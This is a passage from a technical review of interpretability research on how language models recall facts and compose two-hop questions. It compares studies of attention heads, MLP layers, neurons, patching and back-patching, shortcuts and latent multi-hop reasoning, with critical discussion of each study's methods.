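Kim and colleagues report that the language-specific pools barely overlap. The average Jaccard index, the number of heads in both pools divided by the number in either, is 0.017 for Llama and 0.057 for Qwen. They call these "language-idiosyncratic circuits".

Much of that separation comes from how they sorted the heads. Any head that scored highly in all five languages went into the general pool, so the language-specific pools contain only the rest. If the 70 general heads counted as part of each language's set, Llama's Korean and Chinese sets would have 78 and 81 heads and a Jaccard index of at least 0.79. That figure depends on the read-out, which removed heads from the language-specific pools but not the general one. With the pools from before the read-out, the lower bound falls to 0.23. Either way, the low published values don't show that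 Korean and Chinese questions are processed by separate components.

In *Bridging the Language Gap* (AAAI 2026), Sun, Huang and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They worked mainly with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a much smaller model with 784 heads, and used attribution patching to rank the heads on 100 questions per language. Of the ten most important heads, 70% were the same in English, Chinese, Japanese and Arabic. The neurons that respond to particular facts also overlapped a good deal across languages.

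They trace failures to the information that the shared heads pick up. Asked in English for the capital of Anna Faris's country of citizenship, the model answered Washington, but in Italian it answered Toronto. According to their analysis, the same head drew on neurons for America in the English run and neurons for Canada in the Italian one. When they amplified the America neurons and suppressed the Canada ones, the model answered Washington in Italian too. A head that draws on the wrong neurons could still have an output of normal size, so the account fits the equal sizes that Kim and colleagues measured. It fits their results from amplifying heads less well, because doubling the output of a head that carries "Canada" should strengthen the mistake.

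In this smaller model, ablating the top 40 heads reduced accuracy from 87% to almost zero, while ablating random heads had little effect. As with the general heads in Llama, this shows that the model needs these heads for the task, but not what they carry.

Sun and colleagues then retrained only the top 40 heads on 2,000 Japanese examples. Average accuracy across eight languages rose from 15.3% to 18.6%, and they took the gains in other languages as a sign that they had repaired a shared mechanism. But retraining the 100 lowest-ranked heads raised the average to 17.6%, about two-thirds of the gain, so most of the improvement didn't depend on choosing the critical heads. The ranking made more difference in Japanese, where retraining the top 40 raised accuracy from 10% to 20.3% and retraining the bottom 100 raised it to 17.1%.

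The two studies conflict less than their summaries suggest. The heads that Sun and colleagues found in every language correspond roughly to the general pool in Kim and colleagues' scheme, which mattered most in Llama. The language-specific pools mattered more in Qwen 2.5 72B than in Llama. Ablating Qwen's Chinese pool raised the loss by 0.93, almost as much as the 1.02 from ablating its general pool. A list of the top ten heads in a 7-billion-parameter model could easily miss language-specific heads like these.

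### Separate effects on the bridge and the answer

A 2026 study of knowledge editing measured each head's effect twice in GPT-2 Large, an older and much smaller model with 720 heads. The researchers built 100 pairs of clean and corrupted prompts that differed only in their subject. Changing the subject changed both the bridge and the final answer.

They measured the effect on the bridge with the first-hop question, tracking the logit difference between the clean and corrupted bridges. They measured the effect on the final answer with the full two-hop question, tracking the logit difference between the clean and corrupted answers. In each case they denoised one head at a time, at every token position, and calculated what fraction of the original difference this restored.

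They called a head bridge-dominant if its effect on the bridge was more than twice its effect on the final answer, and final-dominant if the reverse was true. Of the heads that an initial gradient-based search had selected, 54 had an effect of at least 1% on one of the two targets:

| Class | Heads |
|---|---|
| Bridge-dominant | 14 |
| Both | 31 |
| Final-dominant | 9 |

The bridge-dominant heads had a median layer of 23 out of 36, and the final-dominant heads a median of 31. About 1.6% of random reassignments of the labels would produce a difference that large. A two-step computation would produce this order, which resembles the order in Gemma, where the heads for the kind of answer mostly came after those for the country.

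The label "bridge-dominant" is easy to misread, because "Canada" is the answer to the first-hop question rather than an unstated intermediate step. A head can help the model output "Canada" there and have no effect when the question asks for the capital. The definition favours such heads because it requires a comparatively small effect on the two-hop answer. A head that brings "Canada" to the last position, where later layers convert it into "Ottawa", should affect both questions, so it would more likely be among the 31 heads in the mixed class. That class could also include heads that only pass on the subject's name, since both questions contain it.

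The 1% threshold is low for 100 cases. The researchers divided before averaging, so a single case with a score of 1 adds 0.01 to the average and can qualify a head by itself. The size of the mixed class and the shift in depth are probably more reliable than any one head's label.

### Patching the bridge without choosing a head

*CaKE* (Yao, Fang and colleagues, 2025) patched the model's representation at the last position of a two-hop prompt, which contains the output of many heads and MLP layers. One of the prompts is "The official currency of the country where the Eiffel Tower is located is". Replacing the representation of France with that of China should change the answer to the renminbi, and replacing the representation of "official currency" with that of "capital" should change it to Paris.

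| Model | Changing the bridge | Changing the relation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 85.35% | 56.20% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 97.29% | 55.40% |

The success rates for the bridge are well above the roughly 40% of cases in which the capital ranked first in the Gemma experiment. This is unsurprising because Yao and colleagues replaced far more of the model's state. Replacing the whole representation leaves no unpatched head at that position and layer to supply France. The rates for the relation may be lower because later heads can still read "official currency" from the earlier tokens, which the patch does not change.

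Patching on this scale also copies whatever else the donor value contains. If the donor prompt asked for a currency too, the patch could copy the finished answer, "renminbi". The calling-code donors avoided this problem in Gemma.

Yao and colleagues also used Patchscopes to look for the bridge at the last position during ordinary runs. On two-hop questions that the models answered correctly, they found it in 67.8% of cases for Llama and 52.9% for Qwen. In Qwen, the patch succeeded 97% of the time. The gap between 53% and 97% could mean that Patchscopes often misses a bridge that is present. It could also mean that the later layers will use an inserted country even on questions where the model normally takes another route. A high patching rate shows that the later layers can use a bridge, but it doesn't by itself show how often the earlier layers supply one.

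Yao and colleagues found more than one kind of failure on questions where the models knew both facts but couldn't combine them. For bridges that the models never managed to use with the second fact, the read-out found the bridge at the last position in fewer than 19% of cases, and usually later in the network. For bridges that the models did use successfully in some other question, it found the bridge there in about 60% of cases, much as it did when the answer was right. Amplifying heads might help with this second kind of failure, where the bridge is already present to be strengthened, but it could do little when the bridge doesn't reach that position.

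### Would the lists agree?

The researchers worked with different models, so nobody can check whether head 30 of layer 24 in Gemma is "the same" head as one in Llama. We can only compare the tests they used.

| Study | What puts a head on the list | Heads listed |
|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | Its output at the last position moves the answer to the donor's country, although the donor asks for another kind of answer | 2 main pairs for geography and 6 for companies, out of 736 |
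| Kim and colleagues | It matters for first-hop and two-hop questions, with a deduction for second-hop questions, and survives ablation | 70 (Llama) and 42 (Qwen) general heads out of 5,120 |
| Knowledge-editing study | Restoring it brings back the first-hop answer more than twice as well as the two-hop answer | 14 out of 720, plus 31 that affect both |
| Sun and colleagues | It ranks highly by estimated effect on the right answer | Top 40 out of 784 |

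Yao and colleagues are missing from the table because their patch doesn't single out any heads.

Suppose a model has a head that copies "Canada" to the last position whenever a question depends on Canada, whether or not the question names the country. Cross-type patching should find this head easily. Kim and colleagues' formula would lower its score because it is useful on the second hop, and the knowledge-editing rule would probably place it in the mixed class. A head that copies only the name "Stephen Harper" would score well under the formula and would also be placed in the mixed class. The comparison of outputs in the Gemma experiment would help to reveal that this second head copies only the name.

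The depths don't match closely either. Gemma's main pairs are in layers 24 and 35 of 46, roughly half and three-quarters of the way through. The heads Kim and colleagues found cluster in layers 14 to 38 of 80 in Llama, but in layers 47 to 57 of 80 in Qwen. Since the same procedure gave quite different locations in two models of similar size, a mismatch between two procedures used on different models is weak evidence about either procedure.

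Running all the searches on one model with the same questions would show how far they agree. Two random lists of 70 heads out of 5,120 would share about one head, so an overlap of even ten would be far more than expected by chance. Heads that matter for almost any question could still produce that overlap. To rule this out, the comparison would need another list of heads, found using questions with no bridge.

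## What MLP layers and earlier tokens contribute to recall

Patching two heads at the comma after Oshawa can change which country Gemma's answer depends on, but it doesn't show how the model retrieves the fact that Oshawa is in Canada. If the heads only relay the country, something else must have produced it first. Most research on this question deals with one-hop facts, such as which country the Colosseum is in, and points mainly to MLP layers at the tokens of the name. A list of last-position heads leaves those layers out.

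### Looking up the fact at the name

The modern account of factual recall began with *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng et al., 2022). The paper describes adding noise to the names in prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and then restoring clean internal values. Restoration did most to recover the correct answer at the last token of the name in the middle layers, where MLP layers had the larger effect, and at the last token of the prompt in later layers, where attention did. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLP layers retrieve facts about the Space Needle once the model has processed the whole name, and that attention carries the result to the end of the prompt.

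They also changed individual facts by editing the weights of a single MLP layer, which seemed to confirm the location. But Hase and colleagues (2023) found that how well an edit works in a layer does not reliably show where the fact is stored. Zhang and Nanda's later tests showed that the sharp peak in the middle layers depended partly on using noise and measuring probability.

Geva and colleagues extended the account in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023). For a prompt like "The Colosseum is in the country of", they described three steps:

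1. MLP layers enrich the representation at the last token of "Colosseum" with many associated facts.
2. Information about the relation, "in the country of", passes to the last position.
3. Attention heads in later layers read the enriched name and extract the fact that the relation calls for.

The enrichment has to cover many facts because the model processes tokens from left to right. When it processes "Colosseum", it has no information yet about whether the question will be about a country, a city or a date. In the capital puzzles, however, twenty solved examples come before Oshawa, so the model could in principle use them to look up only the country.

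Google DeepMind's interpretability team found little sign of such selectivity in *Fact Finding* (2023), a series of posts on how a model recalls athletes' sports. They used Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, and 1,500 athletes from baseball, basketball and American football. Each prompt began with one solved example about golf. When they removed the example and gave the model only the athlete's name, they could still read the sport from its internal values, though slightly less accurately. The model evidently looks up an athlete's sport whether or not anyone has asked about it.

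The researchers then simplified the model piece by piece and checked how often it still distinguished the three sports. The first two layers (0 and 1) gather the parts of the name at its last token. MLP layers 2 to 6 turn the combined name into a representation of the athlete. A few attention heads, especially head 20 of layer 16, then extract the sport. That head's matrices, combined with the model's final matrix, work as a linear classifier that the researchers could apply directly to the residual stream.

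| What remains of the model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Everything | 100% |
| All layers before 16, then the linear classifier | 98% |
| All layers up to 6, then the classifier | about 90% |
| As above, but with only the name as input and no attention from layer 2 onwards | 85% |
| The same, with more MLP layers before the classifier | up to 94% |

The first figure is 100% because the researchers kept only athletes for whom the model gave the right sport a probability above 50%. Guessing among three sports would be right about a third of the time, so 85% from a stack of MLP layers is strong evidence that the lookup needs no attention once the name is assembled. This is the most direct support for the claim that MLP layers retrieve facts. However, telling 40 countries apart is harder than telling three sports apart, and nobody has shown that the same five layers could do it.

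The athlete study also shows that looking only at the last position can be misleading, even for heads. Head 20 of layer 16 acts at that position, but it also acts at the last token of the athlete's name, where it mostly attends to that same token. The next five most important heads get much of their effect from reading what head 20 wrote at the name token. A search that patched heads only at the end of the prompt would attribute this part of head 20's effect to the five heads that relay it.

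The team tried to trace the lookup neuron by neuron from a name to a sport, but after a long effort they could not break it down into steps that a person could read. Single name tokens are usually not enough to identify an athlete, so the MLP layers must respond to combinations of tokens, and they may spread each combination over many neurons that also serve other names. The facts themselves may add to the difficulty. No rule connects a person's name with baseball, or Oshawa with Canada apart from any hints in the spelling, and a network that has memorised thousands of such pairs may have no intermediate step that means anything by itself.

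### An answer as a sum

Geva and colleagues describe extraction as selecting one fact from many. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up the Facts*, found a less selective process, again in Pythia 2.8B. Several components each push the model weakly towards the right answer, and often towards wrong ones too. The model produces the right answer because the contributions towards it add up.

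To see this, they extended the method that splits a token's logit into one share per component. A head's output is a weighted sum over the tokens it attends to, so its share can be split further, by source. Leaving aside some rescaling, the contribution that a head at the last position $n$ makes to the logit of token $t$ by reading position $j$ is

$$c_t(j) = a_{nj}\, x_j W_V W_O\, u_t$$

where $u_t$ is the column of the model's final matrix that belongs to token $t$. Chughtai and colleagues added up these contributions over the tokens of the subject ("The Colosseum") and over the tokens of the relation ("is in the country of"). They found four sources:

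- Subject heads get more than ten times as much of their contribution from the subject as from the relation. They promote facts about the subject regardless of the question. One still promotes "basketball" when the prompt is "Michael Jordan is from the country of".
- Relation heads get more than ten times as much from the relation. After "has the capital city", they promote many capitals and do not favour the right one.
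- Mixed heads read from both.
- MLP layers at the last token promote the whole category that the relation asks for, such as countries or sports, also without favouring the right answer.

Some invented logits show how this can work for the Colosseum:

| Source | Italy | Rome | Spain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Components that respond to the Colosseum | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Components that respond to "country" | 2 | 0 | 2 |
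| Sum | 5 | 3 | 2 |

Neither row alone determines the answer, because Italy is tied with Rome in one and with Spain in the other. When the rows are added, Italy is about 7 times as probable as Rome and 20 times as probable as Spain. No component has to identify the question as being specifically about the Colosseum's country.

Chughtai and colleagues compare this to a network that tests whether a number is divisible by 6. The network could memorise the multiples of 6, or it could add 1 to the logit of "true" if the number is even, add another 1 if it is a multiple of 3, and give "false" a fixed logit of 1.5. (The paper prints −1.5, but then "true" would always have the higher logit.) The numbers 4 and 9 each give "true" a logit of 1, so "false" is higher, while 6 gives "true" a logit of 2, which is higher than "false". They count a mechanism as additive only if its parts differ in what they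 promote, so two identical components that just increase the model's confidence don't qualify.

They suspect that models learn this arrangement because it takes fewer successive steps. A network of limited depth can run several shallow computations in parallel and sum their outputs to produce the answer. Because of the softmax, small contributions to wrong answers also barely lower the right answer's probability, provided the right answer ends up well ahead.

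Chughtai and colleagues give good evidence for the facts they studied, but they wrote the dataset by hand and kept only prompts where the right answer was among the model's top ten predictions. They measured direct contributions to the logits, which understates the effect of components that work through later ones. Splitting contributions by source token can also mislead, because the words "is in the country of" come after "The Colosseum" and heads in earlier layers may have copied information about the building to them. A contribution read from the relation can therefore depend on the subject, and the study found signs of this in the mixed heads. Preliminary results suggest that even relation heads depend more on the subject in larger models.

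In the capital puzzles, Gemma's MLP layers had weaker patching effects than its heads at the last position, and their outputs varied mainly with the kind of answer. Pythia's MLP layers at that position also promote a category, while other components select the answer within it. The additive account explains how MLP layers can contribute to recall despite their weaker patching effects. A boost shared by every capital cancels out of the logit difference between Ottawa and Canberra, but without it both might fall behind "Canada" or "Toronto", and the model would no longer answer with a capital.

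Chughtai and colleagues make the same criticism of the "John and Mary" circuit in *Interpretability in the Wild*. *Interpretability in the Wild* compared the logits of the two names, so it found the components that choose between Mary and John, but not the ones that make the model answer with a name at all. It's legitimate to study only the choice of name, as long as nobody presents the result as a circuit for the whole task.

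### Circuits with heads and MLP layers together

Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers*, searched for factual circuits without assuming which kind of component would matter. They treated GPT-2 Medium as a network of connections between the input, heads, MLP layers and output. They set each connection to zero in turn and discarded it if the log-probability of the right answer barely fell. They did this separately for 14 kinds of knowledge.

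According to their summary, less than 10% of the network kept more than 70% of the performance. The measure was how often the right answer was among the model's top ten tokens. Two of the 14 kinds match the two hops of Gemma's landmark puzzles, from a landmark to its country and from a country to its capital:

| Kind of knowledge | Connections kept | Full model, construction data | Circuit, construction data | Full model, test data | Circuit, test data |
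|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmark to country | 278 | 100% | 60% | 16% | 36% |
| Country to capital | 451 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Country to language | 329 | 100% | 100% | 16% | 75% |
| Fruit to inside colour | 433 | 100% | 20% | 93% | 13% |
| Average of all 14 | | 98% | 73% | 44% | 47% |

The claim of 70% comes from the facts used to build the circuits, most of which the researchers had selected because the model knew them. On the test facts, the averages of 44% and 47% are close, but the individual results differ widely in both directions. The fruit circuit lost almost all of the full model's performance. The capital circuit can't be judged, because the full model never had the right capital in its top ten on the test facts either. Random circuits of the same size scored zero throughout, so the search found connections that matter.

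The language circuit got 75% right and the full model got 16%, so the circuit does not reproduce the model's behaviour. Yao and colleagues suggest that the rest of the model normally adds noise that hides knowledge the circuit contains. That may be true, but setting hundreds of connections to zero also puts the remaining components in a state that is rare in normal use, where they might favour languages in general. A language that is plausible for any country could then reach the top ten without any knowledge of the country in question.

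An example from Yao and colleagues shows how hard it is to separate moving a fact from retrieving it. For "The official language of France is", the word "French" becomes the top candidate at the last position after MLP layer 17. That layer receives the output of two layer-14 heads: a relation head that promotes words like "language", and a head that reads from "France". Earlier work held that this second type of head copies "France" to the last position, where an MLP layer converts it into "French". Yao and colleagues found that the head's output already contained "French", and that "France" had almost no probability at the last position in any layer. They therefore think the head extracts the language from the enriched representation of "France" and the MLP layer strengthens it.

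The low probability of "France" is weak evidence, because a model can represent a country without predicting its name as the next token. The presence of "French" in the head's output is stronger evidence, but the head's matrices could be extracting "French" from a representation to which earlier MLP layers had already added facts about France, as head 20 of layer 16 seems to do with sports in Pythia.

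An editing experiment in the same study shows directly that the information a head carries can depend on what MLP layers write at earlier tokens. The unedited model could not answer a question about a controller made by Intel, and a head in layer 15 copied "controller" to the last position. After an edit to an MLP layer changed what the model wrote at the subject, the same head copied "Intel" instead, even though its own weights had not changed. The edited model also tended to answer "Intel" when asked who created Windows Server, so the altered MLP layer was probably producing an unusually strong signal.

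All these circuits come from models that had finished training. Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (*Time Course MechInterp*, 2025) tracked the components that contribute to factual recall across 40 training snapshots of OLMo-7B. They sorted heads and MLP layers by whether each contributed to predictions in general, or to those involving a particular entity, kind of answer or fact. Early in training the model relied mostly on general components, and more specialised ones emerged later. Heads changed roles more often than MLP layers did. This is consistent with MLP layers storing the facts and heads learning different ways to retrieve them, although a component can keep the same role while the facts in it change. Because heads change roles, a list of important heads may apply only to one stage of training.

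### Down to single neurons

An MLP layer contains thousands of neurons, so saying that "MLP layer 17" contributes to an answer is still vague. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* addressed this by training a separate network to describe the model's activity in more readable units. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* instead used the neurons themselves to analyze the same two-hop question about Dallas.

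The model was Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The researchers used gradients to estimate how much each neuron contributed to the model's five highest logits, and kept those whose share was at least 0.5% of the total. After they had excluded 12 neurons by hand, 257 remained for the Dallas question. The model has nearly 459,000 neurons, so this is about 0.06% of them. From the 257 they picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions, which another system had generated automatically, and sorted them into six groups:

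| Group | Neurons | Layers |
|---|---|---|
| Dallas | 2 | 0 and 5 |
| Texas | 2 | 6 and 21 |
| State | 6 | 0 to 21 |
| Capital | 6 | 3 to 20 |
| Say a capital | 4 | 17 to 23 |
| Say Austin | 3 | 30 and 31 |

The groups match those that Lindsey and colleagues found in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The match is less striking because the researchers already knew of those groups when they chose the 23 neurons by their descriptions. Some descriptions are also loose. One of the two Dallas neurons responds mainly to Houston, and one of the "say Austin" neurons is associated with words ending in "un".

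The interventions are better evidence. When the researchers multiplied each group's activity by a factor between −4 and 4, the model's top answer changed for every group except "state". Suppressing the Texas neurons made the model output capitals of other states, as expected if those neurons represent the bridge concept. The researchers then took the most influential "say a capital" neuron, in layer 23 of 32, and varied its strength between zero and twice its normal value on 50 questions about different cities. In most cases, this could switch the top answer from the capital to the state, for instance from Austin to Texas.

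An explanation of two-hop recall based on heads alone would leave out this neuron. In these cases the model had the state available, and whether it named the state or the capital depended on the neuron. The result doesn't show that the neuron looks up capitals, because it may only favour capitals in general, as the last-position MLP layers do in Pythia, and so shift the summed output from Texas to Austin.

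The circuit of 257 neurons leaves out attention heads, which a list of heads would supply, even though information about Dallas could reach the end of the prompt only through attention. The researchers also held attention patterns fixed when estimating the neurons' contributions, so the scores exclude any effect a neuron has by changing where a head attends. On subject–verb agreement, a simpler task, about 200 neurons were nearly enough to reproduce the model's preference when the researchers ablated the others. For the capitals task, they relied on steering, which shows that the chosen neurons can influence the answer but not that they are enough to produce it.

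In the Anthropic study *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that they usually had to switch off many neurons before a model got a fact wrong. The neurons involved generally represented concepts related to the fact. Shone and Dunlap therefore describe facts as distributed but still readable, and recalled through several paths.

This is compatible with the failure in *Fact Finding* because the two studies examined different things. Shone and Dunlap looked at what a neuron adds to the residual stream. One neuron in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct adds "John" both when the prompt is about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. Its automatic description, based on the text that activates it, doesn't mention John. So a neuron's output can be easy to interpret even when the conditions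 that activate it are not. The Google DeepMind team wanted to explain those conditions, specifically how the early layers get from the tokens of a name to a fact about the person. Knowing that certain neurons add "Canada" to the residual stream wouldn't explain why they activate for Oshawa.

A wrong answer also doesn't prove that the model has lost the fact. In their companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested methods meant to make models forget hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. Switching off a group of neurons may likewise stop a model from answering "Ottawa" by blocking access to the fact without erasing it.

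Estimates of how many neurons a model uses overall help put a figure like 257 in context. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that sends each token through only a few of its many MLP blocks, called experts. Within the chosen experts, they removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations at each step, leaving 320 of 4,096 neurons per layer, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, allowed the same rise in loss for 23 open models and found that other models need a larger share of their neurons. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons per token grew about twentyfold.

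These figures cover everything a model does with ordinary text, so they don't measure the size of a factual circuit, but they make it unlikely that a few hundred neurons chosen by a cut-off are the only ones that affect the answer. Thousands more are active at each token, and many could each contribute slightly less than the 0.5% that the Llama study required.

### Moving, retrieving and adding

The studies support three easily confused claims: attention heads move the fact, MLP layers retrieve it, and the answer is a sum of contributions.

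Only attention heads can move information between positions, but experiments are needed to determine what they move. The transfers in Gemma suggest that some heads move information about the country, but that information may already have been present at the "Oshawa" tokens.

The claim that MLP layers retrieve the fact is about how the model came to represent the country. The best evidence for it is the athlete experiment, where a stack of MLP layers did most of the lookup without attention once the tokens of an athlete's name had been combined. Attention heads may still do the last part of the lookup as they move the fact between tokens, since a head's matrices can turn a representation of France into "French".

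Additivity describes how contributions add up in the logits at the end of the process. MLP layers could still have retrieved the facts earlier, and heads could have moved them. Additivity also doesn't require a bridge concept, because components that respond to Oshawa might promote "Ottawa" directly, while others promote capitals in general.

A weak MLP effect at the last token of the prompt is little evidence that MLP layers don't contribute to recall, because patching there can't disturb a lookup that has already happened at the name. If an MLP layer writes "Canada" at the last token of "Oshawa" and a head then carries it to the comma, patching the head has a large effect and patching MLP layers at the comma has none, even though the model could not recall the country without the earlier MLP layer.

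The effect can also be weak because it is spread across many layers. Suppose ten MLP layers at the last position each add half a logit to Ottawa's lead over Toronto. Patching them one at a time gives ten small effects that a researcher might dismiss, but together they add 5 logits, which multiplies the ratio of Ottawa's probability to Toronto's by about 148. The calling-code donors in Gemma would also have hidden any MLP layer that combines the country with the request.

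A fairer test of the MLP layers would patch several neighbouring layers at a time, at the last token of the place name. The donor could still be a calling-code prompt ending in Oshawa, and the receiver a capital prompt ending in a city whose name has the same number of tokens. If MLP layers supply the country at that token, Ottawa should become a more likely answer. Freezing heads 30 and 31 of layer 24 at their original values should then remove much of the increase, because those heads would no longer pass on the new country. The patched layers might instead carry the identity of Oshawa, so the researchers would also need to compare the layers' outputs for other Canadian cities, universities and landmarks, as Hong and colleagues did with the heads' outputs for Italy and Spain.

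## When a model does not answer through the bridge

Knowing exactly how Gemma looks up Canada at the "Oshawa" tokens and which heads carry it to the comma would explain the answer "Ottawa" only when the model gets there through Canada. A model can also reach the right answer by another route, or find the country and still get the capital wrong.

### Shortcuts

*Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a question about which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The answer is the United States and the bridge is 1984. But Johansson is American, so her name and "United States" appear together in many texts, and a model could have learned that association directly. It could also ignore her name and guess the United States, which has hosted the Summer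 Olympics more often than any other country.

They excluded questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in the training text, since a model could have learned to associate the two. They also excluded questions that a model could guess correctly without using the whole chain. About 85% of the questions in an older two-hop dataset were prone to shortcuts.

Latent composability is the share of two-hop questions a model gets right among those whose two separate facts it knows. On the remaining questions, the best models scored 82.6–84.5% when the bridge was a country but only 5.7–6.7% when it was a year. A search for heads that carry years might therefore have found very little in those models.

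The geography puzzles given to Gemma are a favourable case because their bridges are all countries, but many would probably fail the co-occurrence filter. A shortcut from Florence to Rome can't explain why a patch changes the answer to Ottawa, but it could explain some of Gemma's answers without a patch.

However, co-occurrence doesn't prove that a model takes a shortcut. Even if Oshawa and Ottawa appear together many times in Gemma's training data, Gemma may still use Canada to get from one to the other. A strict filter gives good evidence that the remaining answers involve two steps, but it also discards an unknown number of two-step answers.

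Another way to rule out shortcuts is to teach a model invented facts. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) did this with models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o. The models could combine an invented fact with an already familiar one, which shows that models can combine facts without having seen the subject and answer together. They failed to combine two invented facts, but this failure may apply more to facts learned in fine-tuning than to facts like Canada's capital.

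Newer models do much better on questions designed to resist shortcuts. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, asked questions such as which element's atomic number equals Tesla's age at death. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning. Greenblatt chose question templates on which a model that always gave the most common answer would score below 5%.

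| Model | Two hops | Two hops with filler | Three hops with filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 60% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 31% | 7% |

GPT-4 got 9.7% of the two-hop questions right at its best setting. The filler, a count from 1 to 300 after the question, provides hundreds of extra positions where the model can look things up in parallel, so a search for bridge heads at the last position alone could miss some of the computation. It doesn't give the model more layers to use in sequence, because a head can only read what earlier positions held when they entered its layer. Gemini's reasoning can't be switched off, and Greenblatt puts the chance that hidden reasoning greatly inflated its scores at a bit under 10%.

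Most of the bridges in these questions are numbers, so they are more like years than countries. The very low scores for years were therefore probably not a fixed limit. *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, a later LessWrong post, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra manages roughly four to five hops without written reasoning, even when some of the facts are fairly rare, compared with two to three for GPT-5.6 Sol.

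### Finding the bridge too late

A model can recall that Oshawa is in Canada and that Canada's capital is Ottawa, yet fail to combine the two facts. *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman et al., 2024) proposes that the order of the layers sometimes causes this failure. Each layer runs only once per token, so if the bridge, "Canada", appears after the layers that can turn it into "Ottawa" have already run, the model can no longer use it to reach the answer.

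The study built 82,020 two-hop prompts from Wikidata, such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the bridge is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono. It removed prompts that a model could still answer when they were shortened, either by dropping the subject ("The spouse of the performer is") or the first relation ("The spouse of Imagine is"). It then compared prompts the model answered correctly with those it got wrong even though it could recall each fact separately.

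Using Patchscopes, they looked for Lennon at the last token of "Imagine" and for Ono at the last token of the prompt. They also looked for signs of information passing between the two positions, for example by blocking attention from one to the other in seven neighbouring layers at a time. These are the average layers at which they first detected each step in Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers:

| Step | Right answers | Wrong answers |
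|---|---|---|
| Bridge readable at the end of the subject | 8.9 | 11.9 |
| Information passes to the last token | 10.2 | 7.5 |
| Final answer readable at the last token | 13.5 | 17.2 |

On the prompts the model got wrong, information left the subject about four layers before the bridge became readable there. A head that normally carries the bridge could be working as usual but have nothing useful to copy.

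Part of that gap comes from how Biran and colleagues scored the blocking test. Blocking attention had to make a right answer wrong to count, whereas any change in the generated text counted for a wrong answer. The second criterion is easier to meet, so it tends to give an earlier layer. The bridge itself appeared later on wrong answers in only four of the six models they tested, and by more than one layer in only three.

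Back-patching tests the explanation more directly. Biran and colleagues saved the residual stream at one layer, ran the same prompt again, and inserted the saved value at the same token position in an earlier layer, so the layers in between processed it again. If the model had identified Lennon too late to retrieve his spouse, this would give it another chance. The method doesn't require a donor prompt or knowledge of the bridge.

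Depending on the model and the position, back-patching produced the right answer for 32% to 66% of the prompts that the model had got wrong. A prompt counted as corrected if any combination of source and target layer worked. A 32-layer model has 496 such combinations, and the largest model, with 80 layers, has 3,160. If, hypothetically, each of 496 patches had an independent 0.1% chance of producing the right answer by accident, about 39% of the prompts would count as corrected. Real patches between neighbouring layers have similar effects, so they are not 496 independent chances, but the success rates are still an upper limit on what one fixed choice of layers could achieve. All the originally correct prompts stayed correct, but this means little because only one of the hundreds of patches had to leave the answer intact.

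The pattern of successes is more informative than the rate. In Llama 2 13B, patches at the last token worked best when they moved a value from an upper layer to a lower one. We would expect this if lower layers held facts that upper layers lacked. But it would also fit a simpler explanation, that extra processing helps whether or not the bridge concept appeared late.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (*Layer-Order Inversion*, 2026) question whether models resolve the hops in order. They used Patchscopes on questions with up to four hops. In Llama 3 8B, the final answer to four-hop questions became readable at the last token at layer 4.2 on average, before the first bridge became readable at the subject, at layer 5.6. They didn't find this inversion in two-hop questions. They suggest that early layers recall many related facts at once, including the likely answer, and that later attention layers select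 among them. If so, back-patching might work by giving the model a second round of recall.

However, accidental read-outs can distort an average first layer. If a common answer such as "United States" turns up by accident in many read-outs, its first appearance will tend to be early. Liu and colleagues filtered out noisy read-outs and still found the inversion in the four-hop case. But even if the early trace of the answer is real, there could also be a slower route through the bridges, and the order of appearance doesn't show which one the model relied on.

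### One bridge after another

Nobody can list everything a commercial model was trained on, so it is hard to be sure how the model learned a fact. Researchers avoid this problem by training small models from scratch on invented facts.

In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) trained the smallest version of GPT-2 on 500 invented people in five tiers of 100. Twenty relations, such as "instructor" and "teacher", link each person to people in the next tier. The training text contained every individual fact and a sample of multi-hop questions, and the test questions were not in that sample. With 20,000 training questions, the model got 99.9% of two-hop questions right. It needed ten times as many to reach 94.6% on three hops, and a hundred times as many to reach 100% on four.

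The four-hop model was studied by patching its residual stream at the last token with activations from another four-hop question, whose chain differed by only one person. Suppose the chains are A→B→C→D→E and A→B→X→D→E. If the patch replaces C with X while the model still needs C to find D, the answer should get worse. Once the model has found D, the swap should make no difference. The layers where the patch affects the answer therefore show when the model is using C.

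On average over 3,000 questions, replacing the first bridge had its strongest effect in layer 1, and replacing the second had most of its effect in layers 2 and 3. People later in the chain mattered in deeper layers, which is strong evidence that the model looks up the bridges one after another.

They also prove a lower bound on the number of layers $L$ needed for $k$ hops, assuming that attention doesn't depend on the starting person:

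$$L \ge \frac{k}{8pdH}$$

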